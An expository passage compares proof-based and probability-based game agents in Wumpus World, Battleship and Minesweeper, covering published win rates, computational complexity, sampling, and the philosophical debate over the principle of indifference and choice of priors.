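Researchers have run agents through thousands of simulated Wumpus World caves and Minesweeper boards. The results show how far an agent gets by proof alone, how much it gains by also using probabilities, and how much computing each method needs.

### Proof alone in the cave

Bonet and Geffner (2013), in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*, tested a cave agent that follows the classical rule. It enters only squares it can prove free of pits and monsters, and it heads for the nearest square that might hold the gold and that it can reach safely. Each cave has as many wumpuses as pits, and the agent has no arrow. They ran 1,000 games at each size:

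| Cave | Pits and wumpuses | Hazard density | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 8.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | 4.0% | 98.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 8 | 3.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 × 20 | 16 | 4.0% | 97.8% |
| 25 × 25 | 32 | 5.1% | 94.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 64 | 7.1% | 89.0% |
| 40 × 40 | 256 | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| 50 × 50 | 1,024 | 40.9% | 0.1% |

In every game it failed, the agent survived but got stuck because its observations did not support a safe way to the gold. Bonet and Geffner confirmed this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a list of logical sentences true. They needed the check because their agent reasons with a shortcut that never produces a false proof but can miss a real one, and they found that no failure was due to a missed proof.

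Density affected the agent's win rate much more than cave size did. The agent won almost as often in the 20 × 20 cave as in the 10 × 10 cave, which had the same density but a quarter as many squares. Its win rate collapsed when the density rose from 7% to 16%.

These caves were probably easier than the textbook's. If hazards could be anywhere except the starting square, about 16% of the 5 × 5 caves would have one next to the start, and in those caves the agent could not prove any first step safe. The agent won 93.6% of its 5 × 5 games, so the program that generated the caves presumably kept the squares next to the start clear.

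Bonet and Geffner did not test a gambling agent in the same caves, but the table shows the most that gambling could add. At a density of 4%, it could win at most about two more games in a hundred. At 16%, it could in principle win many more, though some of those caves may have no safe route to the gold.

### Battleship, where a miss is harmless

In Battleship, a grid hides several ships, and the player fires at one square at a time until they have hit every part of every ship. Each shot reveals a ship or water. A miss wastes a shot but does no other harm, so the classical rule against taking steps not proved safe doesn't apply.

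On a 10 × 10 grid with four ships, Bonet and Geffner's program needed 40 shots on average when it fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. It needed 94 when it chose at random from the squares it had not yet fired at. On a 40 × 40 grid with 16 ships, the averages were 724 and 1,573. Each average is over 10,000 games.

The random player is a weak baseline because it ignores what its earlier shots prove, and will fire at a square where no remaining ship could fit. The gap of 54 shots therefore measures the total benefit of using the observations, through proof and shares together.

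### Minesweeper and its first move

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Minesweeper* (2020) describes the standard game. Mines lie at random under a board of covered squares. The player uncovers one square at a time, losing if it holds a mine and winning once every square without a mine is uncovered. Each safe square shows how many of its neighbours hold mines, counting diagonals, so most squares have eight neighbours. If the number is zero, the game automatically uncovers all the neighbours, and does the same for any further zeros. The three classic boards are beginner (8 × 8 with 10 mines), intermediate (16 × 16 with 40) and expert (16 × 30 with 99). The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* notes that the player also knows the total number of mines.

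A number in Minesweeper gives the player more information than a breeze in Wumpus World, but Minesweeper has no equivalent of the ladder out of the cave. If only wins count, stopping is as bad as hitting a mine. The loss $L$ from a failed guess is then 0 and the risk threshold is 1, so any guess that might succeed is better than giving up. Becerra (2015), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Playing Minesweeper*, describes an early program by Andrew Adamatzky that never guessed, so it couldn't start a game and had to begin from a partly uncovered board.

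Practical players therefore use the combined rule from the sealed cave, making every move they can prove safe and guessing when they have none. They differ in how hard they look for proofs and in how they guess. Bonet and Geffner's player picks the square whose share is closest to 0% or 100%, then opens it if the share is near 0% or marks it as a mine if it is near 100%. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017) combines a logical reasoner with naive guesses that favour squares away from the uncovered area. *Exploring Efficient Strategies for Minesweeper* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that uses probabilities to guess. The solver's win rates come from the program's documentation, *MineSweeperProb*, by b1f6c1c4, which covers two versions of the opening. The first version guarantees only that the first square is free of mines, while the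 second guarantees that its neighbours are too, so the first click always shows a zero.

| Player | Opening | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonet and Geffner | not specified | 83.4% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| Schwering, best result | not specified | 87.8% | 85.0% | 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | first square safe | 81.6–81.8% | 78.1–78.2% | 39.6–40.0% |
| Tu and colleagues | neighbours safe too | 90.1–90.3% | 88.9–89.1% | 52.8–53.5% |

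The more lenient opening raises the win rate on the expert board by about 13 percentage points, more than most improvements in play do. Bonet and Geffner's figures are consistent with the stricter opening. With 1,000 games per board, their margin of error is two to three points, so their results match those of Tu and colleagues' solver on the two smaller boards and are slightly worse on the largest.

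Schwering's figures are harder to compare. Schwering's program guesses naively, so it is unlikely to beat a solver that weighs its guesses, yet its win rate on the 8 × 8 board is six percentage points above that solver's under the harder opening. Schwering's games probably had an easier opening. If so, the fair comparison on the expert board is Schwering's 39% against the solver's 53%. Schwering also warns that small differences in the rules may make published results incomparable.

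### How much deduction adds, and how much shares add

Schwering's own table avoids this problem because it varies only the depth of proof and keeps the rules and the guessing the same. At level 0, the reasoner draws only immediate consequences from the clues. Each further level lets it split one more question into cases.

Suppose one clue shows that exactly one of the squares A and B holds a mine, and another shows that exactly one of A, B and C does. Neither clue alone determines whether any particular square is safe. If A holds a mine, C is safe by the second clue. If A is clear, B must hold a mine by the first clue, so C is again safe by the second. A single case split on A is therefore enough to prove that C is safe.

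| Depth of proof | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 30 | Time per 16 × 30 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 1.4% | 0.24 s |
| Level 1 | 87.3% | 84.9% | 37.7% | 0.43 s |
| Level 2 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 39.1% | 0.64 s |
| Level 3 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 39.1% | 4.94 s |

A single split raised the win rate on the expert board from 1.4% to 37.7%. The third split multiplied the running time by almost eight but did not increase the number of games won.

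Becerra's thesis comes closest to a direct test of share-based guessing. Each program played 100,000 games per board, with a safe first click. The beginner board was 9 × 9. Guessing "by position" means trying corners first, then edges, then squares next to the uncovered area, without calculating risks.

| Deduction | Guessing | 9 × 9 | 16 × 16 | 16 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clue at a time | random after a corner start | 71.1% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
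| One clue at a time | by position | 78.9% | 44.4% | 1.3% |
| Clues combined | by position | 90.9% | 74.2% | 26.0% |
| Clues combined | by share | 91.3% | 75.9% | 32.9% |

On the expert board, combining the clues added about 25 points, and switching to shares added another seven. On the two easier boards, shares added less than two. Shares had more opportunity to help in expert games because the share-based player guessed 4.7 times per game there, compared with 1.7 times on the beginner board. The last two programs were written separately, so other differences between them may also contribute to the gap in their results, but Becerra attributes it to guessing.

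The seven points may understate how much accurate shares help. Chris Studholme's share-based player in *Minesweeper as a Constraint Satisfaction Problem* lists the mine arrangements that fit the clues and, by Becerra's account, counts each one equally. This is the same mistake as counting rows in the blocked position. An arrangement with one fewer mine near the clues leaves one more for the rest of the board, which usually allows many more layouts. With 200 squares away from the clues, for example, there are about four times as many ways to place 40 mines as 39.

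### Guessing for information

The safest square is not always the best one to uncover. When the first click is guaranteed to be safe, no square carries any risk, yet the solver of Tu and colleagues wins 39.6% of expert games if it starts in a corner and about 36% if it starts near the middle. A corner has only three neighbours, so about half the time it shows a zero, which opens up part of the board. A square in the middle has eight and shows a zero only about 15% of the time.

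When the first click always shows a zero, the ranking of starting squares reverses, because a square away from the edge uncovers more neighbours. The solver wins 52.8% of games when it starts from the square in the fourth row and fourth column, and 46.7% when it starts from a corner.

*TeddySweeper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2013) applied the same idea to later guesses. The program works out which numbers a square might show and what the player could deduce from each. A number scores 20 points if a single clue would then determine whether another square holds a mine, 15 if the player would have to compare clues, and 10 if the player could deduce nothing. In one example, three squares each have a 1/3 chance of holding a mine, but two of them score 13.3 on average and the third only 6.7. A player that considers only the chance of a mine would treat all three as equal.

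*TeddySweeper* won 38.8% of expert games and 77.8% of intermediate ones. A version that used only shares won 36.4% and 74.5%, but it ran under a time limit, which may explain part of the difference. The scores of 20, 15 and 10 roughly approximate the real value of a position, which is the chance of winning from there.

### Winning without a guess

Bonet and Geffner's guess counts give a lower bound on how often proof alone is enough after the first click. Their player made 606 guesses in 1,000 beginner games, so at most 606 games included a guess and at least 394 had none. On the intermediate board, it made 670 guesses, so at least 330 games had none. On the expert board, it made 2,476 guesses, which is more than the number of games, so this method gives no useful bound.

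*Neural Network Learner for Minesweeper* (2022) tested a trained neural network with and without guessing. Without guessing, the network won less than half as many intermediate games and about a third as many expert games. A learned player can overlook a safe move that a logical search would find, so these results may underestimate how many games can be won by logic alone.

### What happens as boards grow

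*Phase transition for Minesweeper* (Louf, 2025) proves that very large boards are almost always winnable by proof or almost always unwinnable, depending on the density of mines. Let $n$ be the number of squares on the board and $p$ the chance that each square holds a mine. The critical density is of the order of $n^{-1/6}$, so it shrinks as boards grow. If $p$ becomes vanishingly small compared with $n^{-1/6}$, a player that uses only proof after the first click wins with probability approaching 1. If $p$ becomes much larger than $n^{-1/6}$, the chance of winning approaches 0 for every player, including a Bayesian with unlimited computing power. If $p$ stays in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, the best player's chance of winning stays away from both 0 and 1.

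The exponent comes from the smallest pattern, away from the edges, that no player can resolve:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | clue | clue | mine |
| clue | ? | ? | clue |
| clue | ? | ? | clue |
| mine | clue | clue | mine |

The four covered squares hold two mines, on one diagonal or the other. Each clue touches two of these squares, and one of the two is a mine in either case. The clues and the total number of mines are therefore the same for both diagonals, so the player has to guess with even odds.

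The pattern needs six mines, so the probability that a small region contains it is proportional to $p^6$, and the number of copies on the whole board is proportional to $np^6$. That number stays constant if $p$ shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ and grows without limit if $p$ shrinks more slowly. Each copy halves the chance of winning, so with ten copies the chance is less than one in a thousand.

On a sparse board, the player starts in a corner, and the zeros uncover almost everything. This leaves separate islands with at most five mines each, too small to contain an ambiguous pattern, so the player can clear them one by one. The whole procedure takes time proportional to the number of squares.

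The theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify the density at which a board of a given size becomes hopeless, so it does not predict results on the standard boards. For the 480 squares of the expert board, $n^{-1/6}$ is about 0.36, well above the board's density of 0.21, yet the solver of Tu and colleagues still loses about 60% of games under the harsher opening.

The losses also have other causes, since the six-mine pattern appears on only about one expert board in 190. At a density of 21%, the islands merge into larger ambiguous patterns. Edges also matter, because three mines and a corner are enough to create an ambiguous pattern. In Louf's limit, the mines near the critical density are so sparse that almost none lie near an edge. Boards also have to be enormous for the limit to be a good approximation, because dividing $n^{-1/6}$ by ten takes a million times as many squares.

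Schwering and the team of Bonet and Geffner each tested a 32 × 64 board, which had the same density as the intermediate board but eight times as many squares. Schwering's win rate fell from 85% on the intermediate board to 70% on the larger one, while Bonet and Geffner's stayed at about 80%.

Adding a mine can make a board easier. Louf shows that an extra mine in the right place can let the player solve the six-mine pattern.

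*The Mine Sweeper Game Percolation and Complexity* (2014) studies a game closer to Wumpus World, in which the player has to walk out of an infinite minefield. If mines are rare enough, the player may escape. But at some densities the player is certain to die even though an endless mine-free path exists, because the player cannot find it from the clues in time. Some of the crowded caves where Bonet and Geffner's agent failed may also have had a safe route that it could not identify.

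### How hard the questions are

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Question about a Minesweeper board | Class | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Does any arrangement of mines fit the clues? | NP-complete | Problems where someone can quickly check evidence for a "yes" |
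| Can the player prove any covered square safe or mined? | coNP-complete | Problems where someone can quickly check evidence for a "no" |
| How many arrangements fit the clues? | #P-complete | Problems of counting solutions that are each quick to check |

In Becerra's explanation of the coNP result, two arrangements of mines for each covered square, one with a mine there and one without, are enough to show that the player has no provable move, as long as they all fit the clues. Finding these arrangements can take very long, but checking them is quick.

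Counting the layouts that fit the observations is harder than proving a square safe or dangerous. The exact share of those layouts in which a square is dangerous also shows whether such a proof exists, since a share of 0 proves the square safe and a share of 1 proves it dangerous. A Bayesian player that calculates exact shares therefore does more work than a classical player.

Optimal play is harder still, because the player also has to consider what each click might reveal and how to respond. De Bondt proved in *The computational complexity of Minesweeper* (2012) that playing for the highest chance of winning is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PP. Solving a problem in PP means deciding whether more than half of all cases meet a condition that is quick to check in each case. If the chance of winning may be extremely small, optimal play is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains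 every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Gaspers and colleagues (2018), in *Minesweeper with Limited Moves*, consider a player who has to locate all the mines with a limited number of clicks. If no clicks are left, the problem is coNP-complete when the player must be certain and PP-complete when the required probability can be any number. With clicks left, it is PSPACE-complete in both cases. Planning ahead is therefore as hard in the worst case for a classical player as for a Bayesian one.

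These results apply to the hardest boards that anyone could construct. De Bondt's boards, for instance, contain mines arranged to act as a logic circuit, which the player can uncover after an opening guess with a 99% chance of success. Random boards are usually much easier, and in Schwering's tests two case splits were enough to find every proof that made a difference.

Near-optimal play can still take a lot of computing time on random boards. Tu and colleagues' solver has a slower setting that raises its expert win rate from 39.6% to 40.0% under the harsher opening. According to its documentation, 200 million games took about 15 hours on an eight-core machine at the faster setting, while 100 million took 537 hours at the slower one, or about 70 times as long per game.

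### Splitting the board

Solvers save the most time by dividing the board into parts that don't affect each other. Becerra's program links two covered squares if the same clue touches both, then handles each linked group separately. If 20 covered squares form a single group, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to fill them, but if they form two groups of ten, the program has to check only $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2{,}048$.

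Wu and colleagues give an example with two areas of the board, one with three possible arrangements and one with five. A program that handles the whole board at once lists 3 × 5 = 15 combinations, while one that handles the areas separately lists 3 + 5 = 8 arrangements. In their expert test of 10,000 games, handling the areas separately reduced the running time from more than two months to about 16 hours.

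In Minesweeper, the fixed number of mines still makes the groups depend on each other, as a fixed number of pits does in the cave. To find the exact share of arrangements in which a square holds a mine, a solver has to count how many arrangements of each group use one mine, two mines and so on, then combine the groups so that the total number of mines is correct. This is much faster than listing every combination.

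Bonet and Geffner divide the problem into smaller, overlapping parts. Their program keeps a table for each clue, covering the clue's square and its neighbours, so each table has at most nine squares and 512 combinations. After every observation, it deletes the entries that conflict with overlapping tables. This takes about a hundredth of a second per decision, but comparing tables in pairs can miss a conclusion that depends on many of them together, which is why the SAT check was necessary in Wumpus World.

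The approach also works on much larger versions of the monster grid that Brafman and Shani used, where a safe plan always exists. Planners that computed the complete tree in advance had solved grids up to 7 × 7, and those that replanned along the way had solved grids up to 20 × 20. Bonet and Geffner's program solved grids larger than 100 × 100 in real time. They caution that their program also chose its moves differently, so the faster reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

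### Sampling in place of counting

When there are too many states to count, an agent can estimate the probability of a hazard in a given square from a random sample of possible states. It discards or gives less weight to states that do not fit its observations, then calculates the share of the remaining sample with a hazard in that square. A *particle filter* updates the weights of the sampled states after each observation.

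In Battleship, sampling can work about as well as other methods, but it takes more computing time. Bonet and Geffner compare their program with one by Silver and Veness that uses a particle filter and runs 65,000 simulations before each shot. Both programs needed about 40 shots on the 10 × 10 grid, but Silver and Veness's took around two seconds per game, while Bonet and Geffner's took a hundredth of a second.

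*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests sampling in Minesweeper. A language model wrote the rules of the game as a program, based on a task description and ten recorded games, and a planner used that program with a particle filter. The planner won 67% of games at the easy setting. It failed on the medium and hard boards, which require 30 and 54 safe clicks in a row, even when the researchers gave it the correct rules. They attribute these failures to the particle filter and the difficulty of planning over so many clicks.

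Ten mines can be arranged on an 8 × 8 board in about 151 billion ways. As clues accumulate, only a tiny fraction of these layouts remain consistent with them, so a small sample may contain none. Sampling is easy in the blocked position of the textbook cave, because about 15% of randomly generated caves fit the observations.

Sampling also cannot prove that a square is safe, even if no sample puts a mine there. If a square has a 1% chance of holding a mine, 100 independent samples will all show it clear 37% of the time. An agent that treated such squares as proved safe would risk hitting a mine each time it clicked one, and those risks add up over 54 clicks. A program can avoid this by using logic to find the safe squares and samples only to rank the others.

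### When to look in a noisy cave

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) modifies Wumpus World so that the agent receives noisy signals of breeze, stench and glitter and isn't sure of its own position. The cave has 25 possible layouts of pit, wumpus and gold. The agent can use a turn to scan, which makes the signals sharper for one step. Even with sharper signals, it has to compare readings from several places to locate a pit.

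If any signal could be wrong, no signal rules out a layout, so a classical agent can't prove anything from what it senses. All five planners in the test therefore used probabilities. Each played 1,000 games. The best succeeded in 40.7% of them, and the others in 24.0%, 5.5%, 5.0% and 1.2%.

The best planner gave a bonus to actions expected to reveal something about the layout. The agent in the earlier cave examples needed no such bonus because it computed how each possible observation would change its next move. The planners in this test do not do this for every possible observation, so without the bonus they can treat a scan as a wasted turn.

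A second test by the same researchers shows this more clearly. An agent crosses a small grid with three rocks, each either good or bad, and can check a rock from a distance before deciding whether to collect it. The planner with the bonus checked the rocks, collected 98.7% of the good ones and averaged 4.01 points. The other four planners went straight to the exit for 1 point, because they assigned no value to checking and collecting an unchecked rock loses points on average.

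## Which states should count equally

An agent's observations leave it with a set of consistent states. To calculate each outcome's share of that set, the agent also needs a weight for each state, which the observations do not provide. The classical reasoner in *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* objects that the weights come from the agent's own choices. The number of states that lead to each outcome depends on how the agent describes the world, so an outcome's share may reflect the description more than the world.

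The blocked position gives this objection some force. Suppose again that surviving a step into [1,3] gains 1,000 points, dying loses 1,000 and leaving scores 0, so the risk threshold is 0.5. The table compares three agents that have felt the same breezes but started with different *priors*, the weights they gave to states before observing anything:

| Prior | Pit in [2,2] | Pit in [1,3] | Average score for entering [1,3] | Choice |
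|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three pits, all such caves equal | 0.87 | 0.28 | 447 | enter |
| Density of 0.2 in each square | 0.86 | 0.31 | 379 | enter |
| Equal weight for each of the five pit patterns | 0.80 | 0.60 | −200 | leave |

All three agents rate [2,2] as the most dangerous square, but the agent that weights the five patterns equally does not take a step that the other two take.

If the cave has exactly three pits, giving the five patterns equal weight repeats the earlier mistake of counting rows instead of caves. But if an agent knows nothing about the number of pits and counts all 32,768 caves equally, each pattern stands for 1,024 caves, so equal weights are correct and the shares are 0.80 and 0.60. The rule "count every state equally" therefore fits both the top and bottom rows, which lead to different actions.

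### How much the pit density matters

Let $d$ be the pit density, with pits still independent of one another. As in the sealed cave, the caves with a pit in [2,2] have a combined weight of $d$, and those with a pit in [1,3] have a combined weight of $d^2(2-d)$. The second weight is $d$ times $d(2-d)$, the chance that [2,2], [3,1] or both also hold a pit, which the breeze in [2,1] requires. The total for all five patterns is

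$$d(1-d)^2 + 3d^2(1-d) + d^3 = d(1+d-d^2).$$

Dividing by this total gives the shares:

$$P(\text{pit in }[2,2]) = \frac{1}{1+d-d^2}, \qquad P(\text{pit in }[1,3]) = \frac{d(2-d)}{1+d-d^2}.$$

| Density | Pit in [2,2] | Pit in [1,3] | Choice at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.17 | enter [1,3] |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.31 | enter [1,3] |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | enter [1,3] |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | leave |
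| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | leave |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | leave |

The decision changes where the share for [1,3] equals 1/2. Setting the formula to 1/2 gives $d^2 - 3d + 1 = 0$, whose solution between 0 and 1 is $d = (3-\sqrt{5})/2$, or about 0.38. If dying loses 3,000 points, the threshold is 0.25 and the decision changes at a density of about 0.15.

The row for a density of 0.5 matches the agent that weights the five patterns equally, because every cave has the same weight when each square is as likely to hold a pit as not. An agent that counts all caves equally because it knows nothing about the density has in effect assumed a density of 0.5, or an average of 7.5 pits per cave.

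The share for [2,2] is at least 0.80 at every density, so that square is never worth entering at a threshold of 0.5. In the sealed cave, the ranking of the squares also stayed the same at every density. The ranking holds even when pits are not independent, as long as the prior gives the same weight to caves with the same number of pits. The pattern with pits in [2,2] and [3,1] then weighs as much as the pattern with pits in [1,3] and [3,1], so the two cancel when the agent compares [2,2] with [1,3]. Only the pattern with a pit in [2,2] alone remains. The square [2,2] is therefore riskier than [1,3] by that pattern's share, which is 59 percentage points with three pits and 20 points when all patterns have equal weight.

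An agent that has to enter one of the three squares can choose well knowing only that the squares are alike, but an agent that can leave also needs to know roughly how common pits are.

### The principle of indifference

An agent that knows nothing about the density might give possibilities equal probability when it has no reason to think one more likely than another. John Maynard Keynes (1921) called this rule the *principle of indifference* in *A Treatise on Probability*. He traced it to James Bernoulli and set out to show that it leads to contradictions as it stands.

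In one of Keynes's examples, someone knows nothing about the colour of a book. They have no more reason to think that it is red than that it isn't, so they give "red" a probability of 1/2. But they can reason the same way about "black" and "blue", and the probabilities of three different colours cannot add up to more than 1.

Another example concerns a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no information about the size or population of these countries, the principle gives each a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain can be grouped together as the British Isles. If the choice is described as one between France and the British Isles, the principle gives France a probability of 1/2, even though only the list of names has changed.

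Quantities on a continuous scale cause more trouble, because there are endless ways to measure them. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. The answer depends on which measurement the principle treats as evenly spread:

| Evenly spread quantity | Full range | Range for edges under 1 cm | Probability |
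|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, since a cube has an edge under 1 cm exactly when its faces are under 1 cm² and its volume is under 1 cm³. Van Fraassen objects that the principle fails by its own standard. Its appeal comes from the idea that essentially identical problems must have identical solutions, but it gives this problem three different solutions.

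The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of such paradoxes in 1889. In the best known, someone draws a chord at random across a circle. How likely is the chord to be shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle? Keynes goes through three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random. The chord is shorter than the side for two-thirds of the possible directions, so the answer is 2/3.
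- Fix the direction and choose the distance from the centre at random. The chord is shorter if it lies more than half a radius from the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The midpoint must lie outside an inner circle with half the radius, which leaves three-quarters of the area, so the answer is 3/4.

Keynes kept the principle but proposed applying it only to *indivisible* alternatives, ones that the agent cannot split into smaller alternatives of the same form. "The British Isles" splits into Ireland and Great Britain, so the agent cannot count it equally with France. "Not red" splits into black, blue and the rest. A range of lengths always contains shorter ranges, so in cases like the cube factory the restricted principle often gives no answer. In the chord problem, Keynes pictured the chord as a very thin area. This area is a triangle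 when one end of the chord is fixed and a strip with parallel sides when its direction is fixed, so the different answers belong to different problems.

The repair gives answers in a finite cave. If the cave has exactly three pits, the five patterns contain unequal numbers of caves, so the agent should count the 76 caves rather than the patterns. If the agent knows nothing about the number of pits, it should count all the caves equally, which gives shares of 0.80 and 0.60.

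Philosophers still disagree about how seriously the paradoxes undermine the indifference principle. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* recasts the dispute as the mathematical question of whether some set of constraints could make the probabilities agree across all descriptions of the same events. It concludes that the principle's validity remains undecided, because nobody has proved or disproved that such constraints exist.

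### Carnap's two ways of weighting states

Even with a finite list of alternatives, the principle can support two sets of weights. Keynes illustrates this with two face-down cards from different packs. Someone turns one over, sees that it is black, and asks for the chance that the other is black too.

If the four possible arrangements of two cards (black–black, black–red, red–black and red–red) have equal weight, the first card's colour gives no information about the second's. After a black first card, the chance that the second is black is therefore 1/2. If instead every *number* of black cards has equal weight, then two, one and none each have probability 1/3. The first card is certain to be black if both are, but has only an even chance if one is, so seeing a black first card raises the chance that the second is black to 2/3.

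Keynes thought that only treating each arrangement as equally likely was legitimate. Among four balls, for example, two can be black in six ways but one can be black in only four, and an agent that treats one black ball and two black balls as equally likely ignores this difference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to derive probabilities from logic alone, preferred to treat each possible number of black balls as equally likely.

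The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains Carnap's method with three objects, each of which may or may not have some property. A *state description* specifies which objects have it, so there are eight. A *structure description* specifies only how many have it, so there are four. Carnap gave each structure description a weight of 1/4 and divided that weight equally among its state descriptions:

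| Objects with the property | State descriptions | Weight of each if all eight are equal | Weight of each under Carnap's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If all state descriptions have equal weight, finding that the first object has the property leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2. Under Carnap's method, the probability rises to 2/3, so the agent learns from experience.

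Carnap's method has the serious advantage of letting an agent learn from the squares it has crossed. Suppose 15 squares of a cave may hold pits, and an agent that cannot feel breezes has found 14 of them clear. If it counts every arrangement of pits as equally likely, it still gives the last square a 50% chance of holding a pit. If it uses Carnap's method, which gives equal weight to every possible number of pits from 0 to 15, the chance falls to 1 in 16.

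In the blocked position, Carnap's method makes caves with few pits more likely, because the agent has found [1,2] and [2,1] clear. The pattern with a pit only in [2,2] gets twice the weight of each of the other four patterns. Out of a total weight of 6, patterns with a pit in [2,2] have 5 and patterns with a pit in [1,3] have 3, so the probabilities of a pit are 0.83 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.5, entering [1,3] is therefore worth exactly as much as leaving.

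A small change in how the problem is described breaks the tie. Under the rules, [1,1] never holds a pit, so it was not among the 15 possible places. If the agent instead treats [1,1] as a sixteenth possible place that it has found clear, the share for [1,3] falls to 0.44 and the agent steps in. With a fixed density of 0.2, the same change makes no difference.

Carnap later proposed a whole family of methods, with a number $\lambda$ that controls how slowly the agent learns. If $s_j$ of the first $s$ objects were of kind $j$, and there are $k$ kinds, the chance that the next is of kind $j$ is

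$$\frac{s_j + \lambda/k}{s+\lambda}.$$

With two kinds, "pit" and "clear", $\lambda = 2$ gives the weights of Carnap's original method, and a very large $\lambda$ counts all caves almost equally. The share for [1,3] rises from 0.43 when $\lambda$ is near 0 to 0.60 when it is very large. The agent should therefore enter if $\lambda$ is below 2 and leave if it is above 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that no value of $\lambda$ seems correct. If so, logic alone does not determine whether to enter.

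### What any method must give up

Halpern and Koller prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that no method can avoid all these conflicts and still reach useful conclusions from plain facts.

When nothing is known about an object, the probability assigned to its being colourful can depend on the language used to describe it. If the language has only the word "colourful", the object either is or isn't, and symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2. But if "colourful" means "red, blue or green", and the language has a separate word for each colour, each of the three words may or may not apply, which gives eight combinations. At least one colour is present in seven of them, so treating the combinations as equally likely gives a probability of 7/8.

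Both answers come from *maximum entropy*, a generalisation of the principle of indifference that the physicist Edwin Jaynes championed. It picks the most evenly spread probability distribution that fits what the agent knows. Halpern and Koller asked whether dependence on language was a fault of this method alone or of every method.

The same problem arises in the cave. Suppose the agent learns that pits can be deep or shallow. Each square now has no pit, a shallow pit or a deep pit, and an agent that counts all combinations equally in effect raises the pit density from 1/2 to 2/3. Among the combinations that fit its observations, the share with a pit in [1,3] rises from 0.60 to 0.73, even though both kinds of pit are fatal.

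Halpern and Koller first consider a strict requirement called *robustness*. A method is robust if adding a definition that links old words to new ones, but gives no new information about the old ones, changes none of its conclusions. Halpern and Koller prove that a robust method can do little more than logical deduction. If the facts imply only that a probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, the method can at most rule out exactly 0.2 and exactly 0.6.

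They then try a weaker requirement, *representation independence*, which says that a method must give the same answers under every *faithful* translation from one language to another. A translation is faithful if it keeps all the logical relations between statements and adds none. Translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" can be faithful, but translating two unrelated words as the same new word is not, because it adds the information that they mean the same thing.

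The main steps of the argument about plain facts are short:

1. Suppose a method concludes from no information that "colourful" has probability $\alpha$, which is above 0 and below 1.
2. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" must also have probability $\alpha$. The same goes for "blue" and "green".
3. Let the three colours exclude one another. The probability of "red, blue or green" is then $3\alpha$.
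4. Translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is also faithful, so that probability must be $\alpha$ as well.
5. But $3\alpha$ equals $\alpha$ only if $\alpha$ is 0, which contradicts the first step.

The full theorem covers any set of facts that the agent knows for certain. From these, a representation-independent method can conclude that a statement has probability 1 if the facts prove it and 0 if they refute it. Otherwise, it can conclude at most that the probability is between 0 and 1. These are the classical agent's three verdicts: determined to be true, determined to be false, and undetermined.

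Some representation-independent methods go beyond deduction when the agent's knowledge includes probabilities, but the example Halpern and Koller give, which turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3", is of no practical interest. They also prove that no such method can assume by default that unrelated facts are independent. Without that assumption, an agent in the cave could not ignore the distant squares when calculating the shares near the start.

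Norton (2021), in *Why Not Bayes*, reaches much the same position with a different argument. Norton regards the principle of indifference as a truism and blames the paradoxes on the assumption that support for a statement must be a probability. Suppose France, Ireland and Great Britain have equal support, and France still has the same support as "Ireland or Great Britain" when those two are merged. Then "Ireland or Great Britain" has the same support as "Ireland". Repeating this argument gives every undetermined statement the same value. These values cannot be probabilities, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives must add up.

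An agent that reasoned this way in the sealed cave could not rank the squares. But it would also be ignoring its knowledge that the squares are alike. Norton accepts Bayesian methods wherever background facts justify the probabilities, and does not recommend such neutrality for every problem.

### Agents that start from a given prior

Halpern and Koller's theorem on language dependence concerns methods that have to produce probabilities from the facts alone, not every Bayesian calculation. As they explain, a Bayesian who already has a prior updates it, and two descriptions of the same evidence have the same effect.

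A change of language does require the agent to translate its prior. In Halpern and Koller's example, someone with definite beliefs about where an object is would write them differently using distances along two axes than using a distance and an angle, but the beliefs would be the same. In the cave, an agent that starts with a pit density of 0.2 and then learns about deep and shallow pits should divide the 0.2 between them. The shares stay at 0.86 and 0.31 regardless of how the agent divides it.

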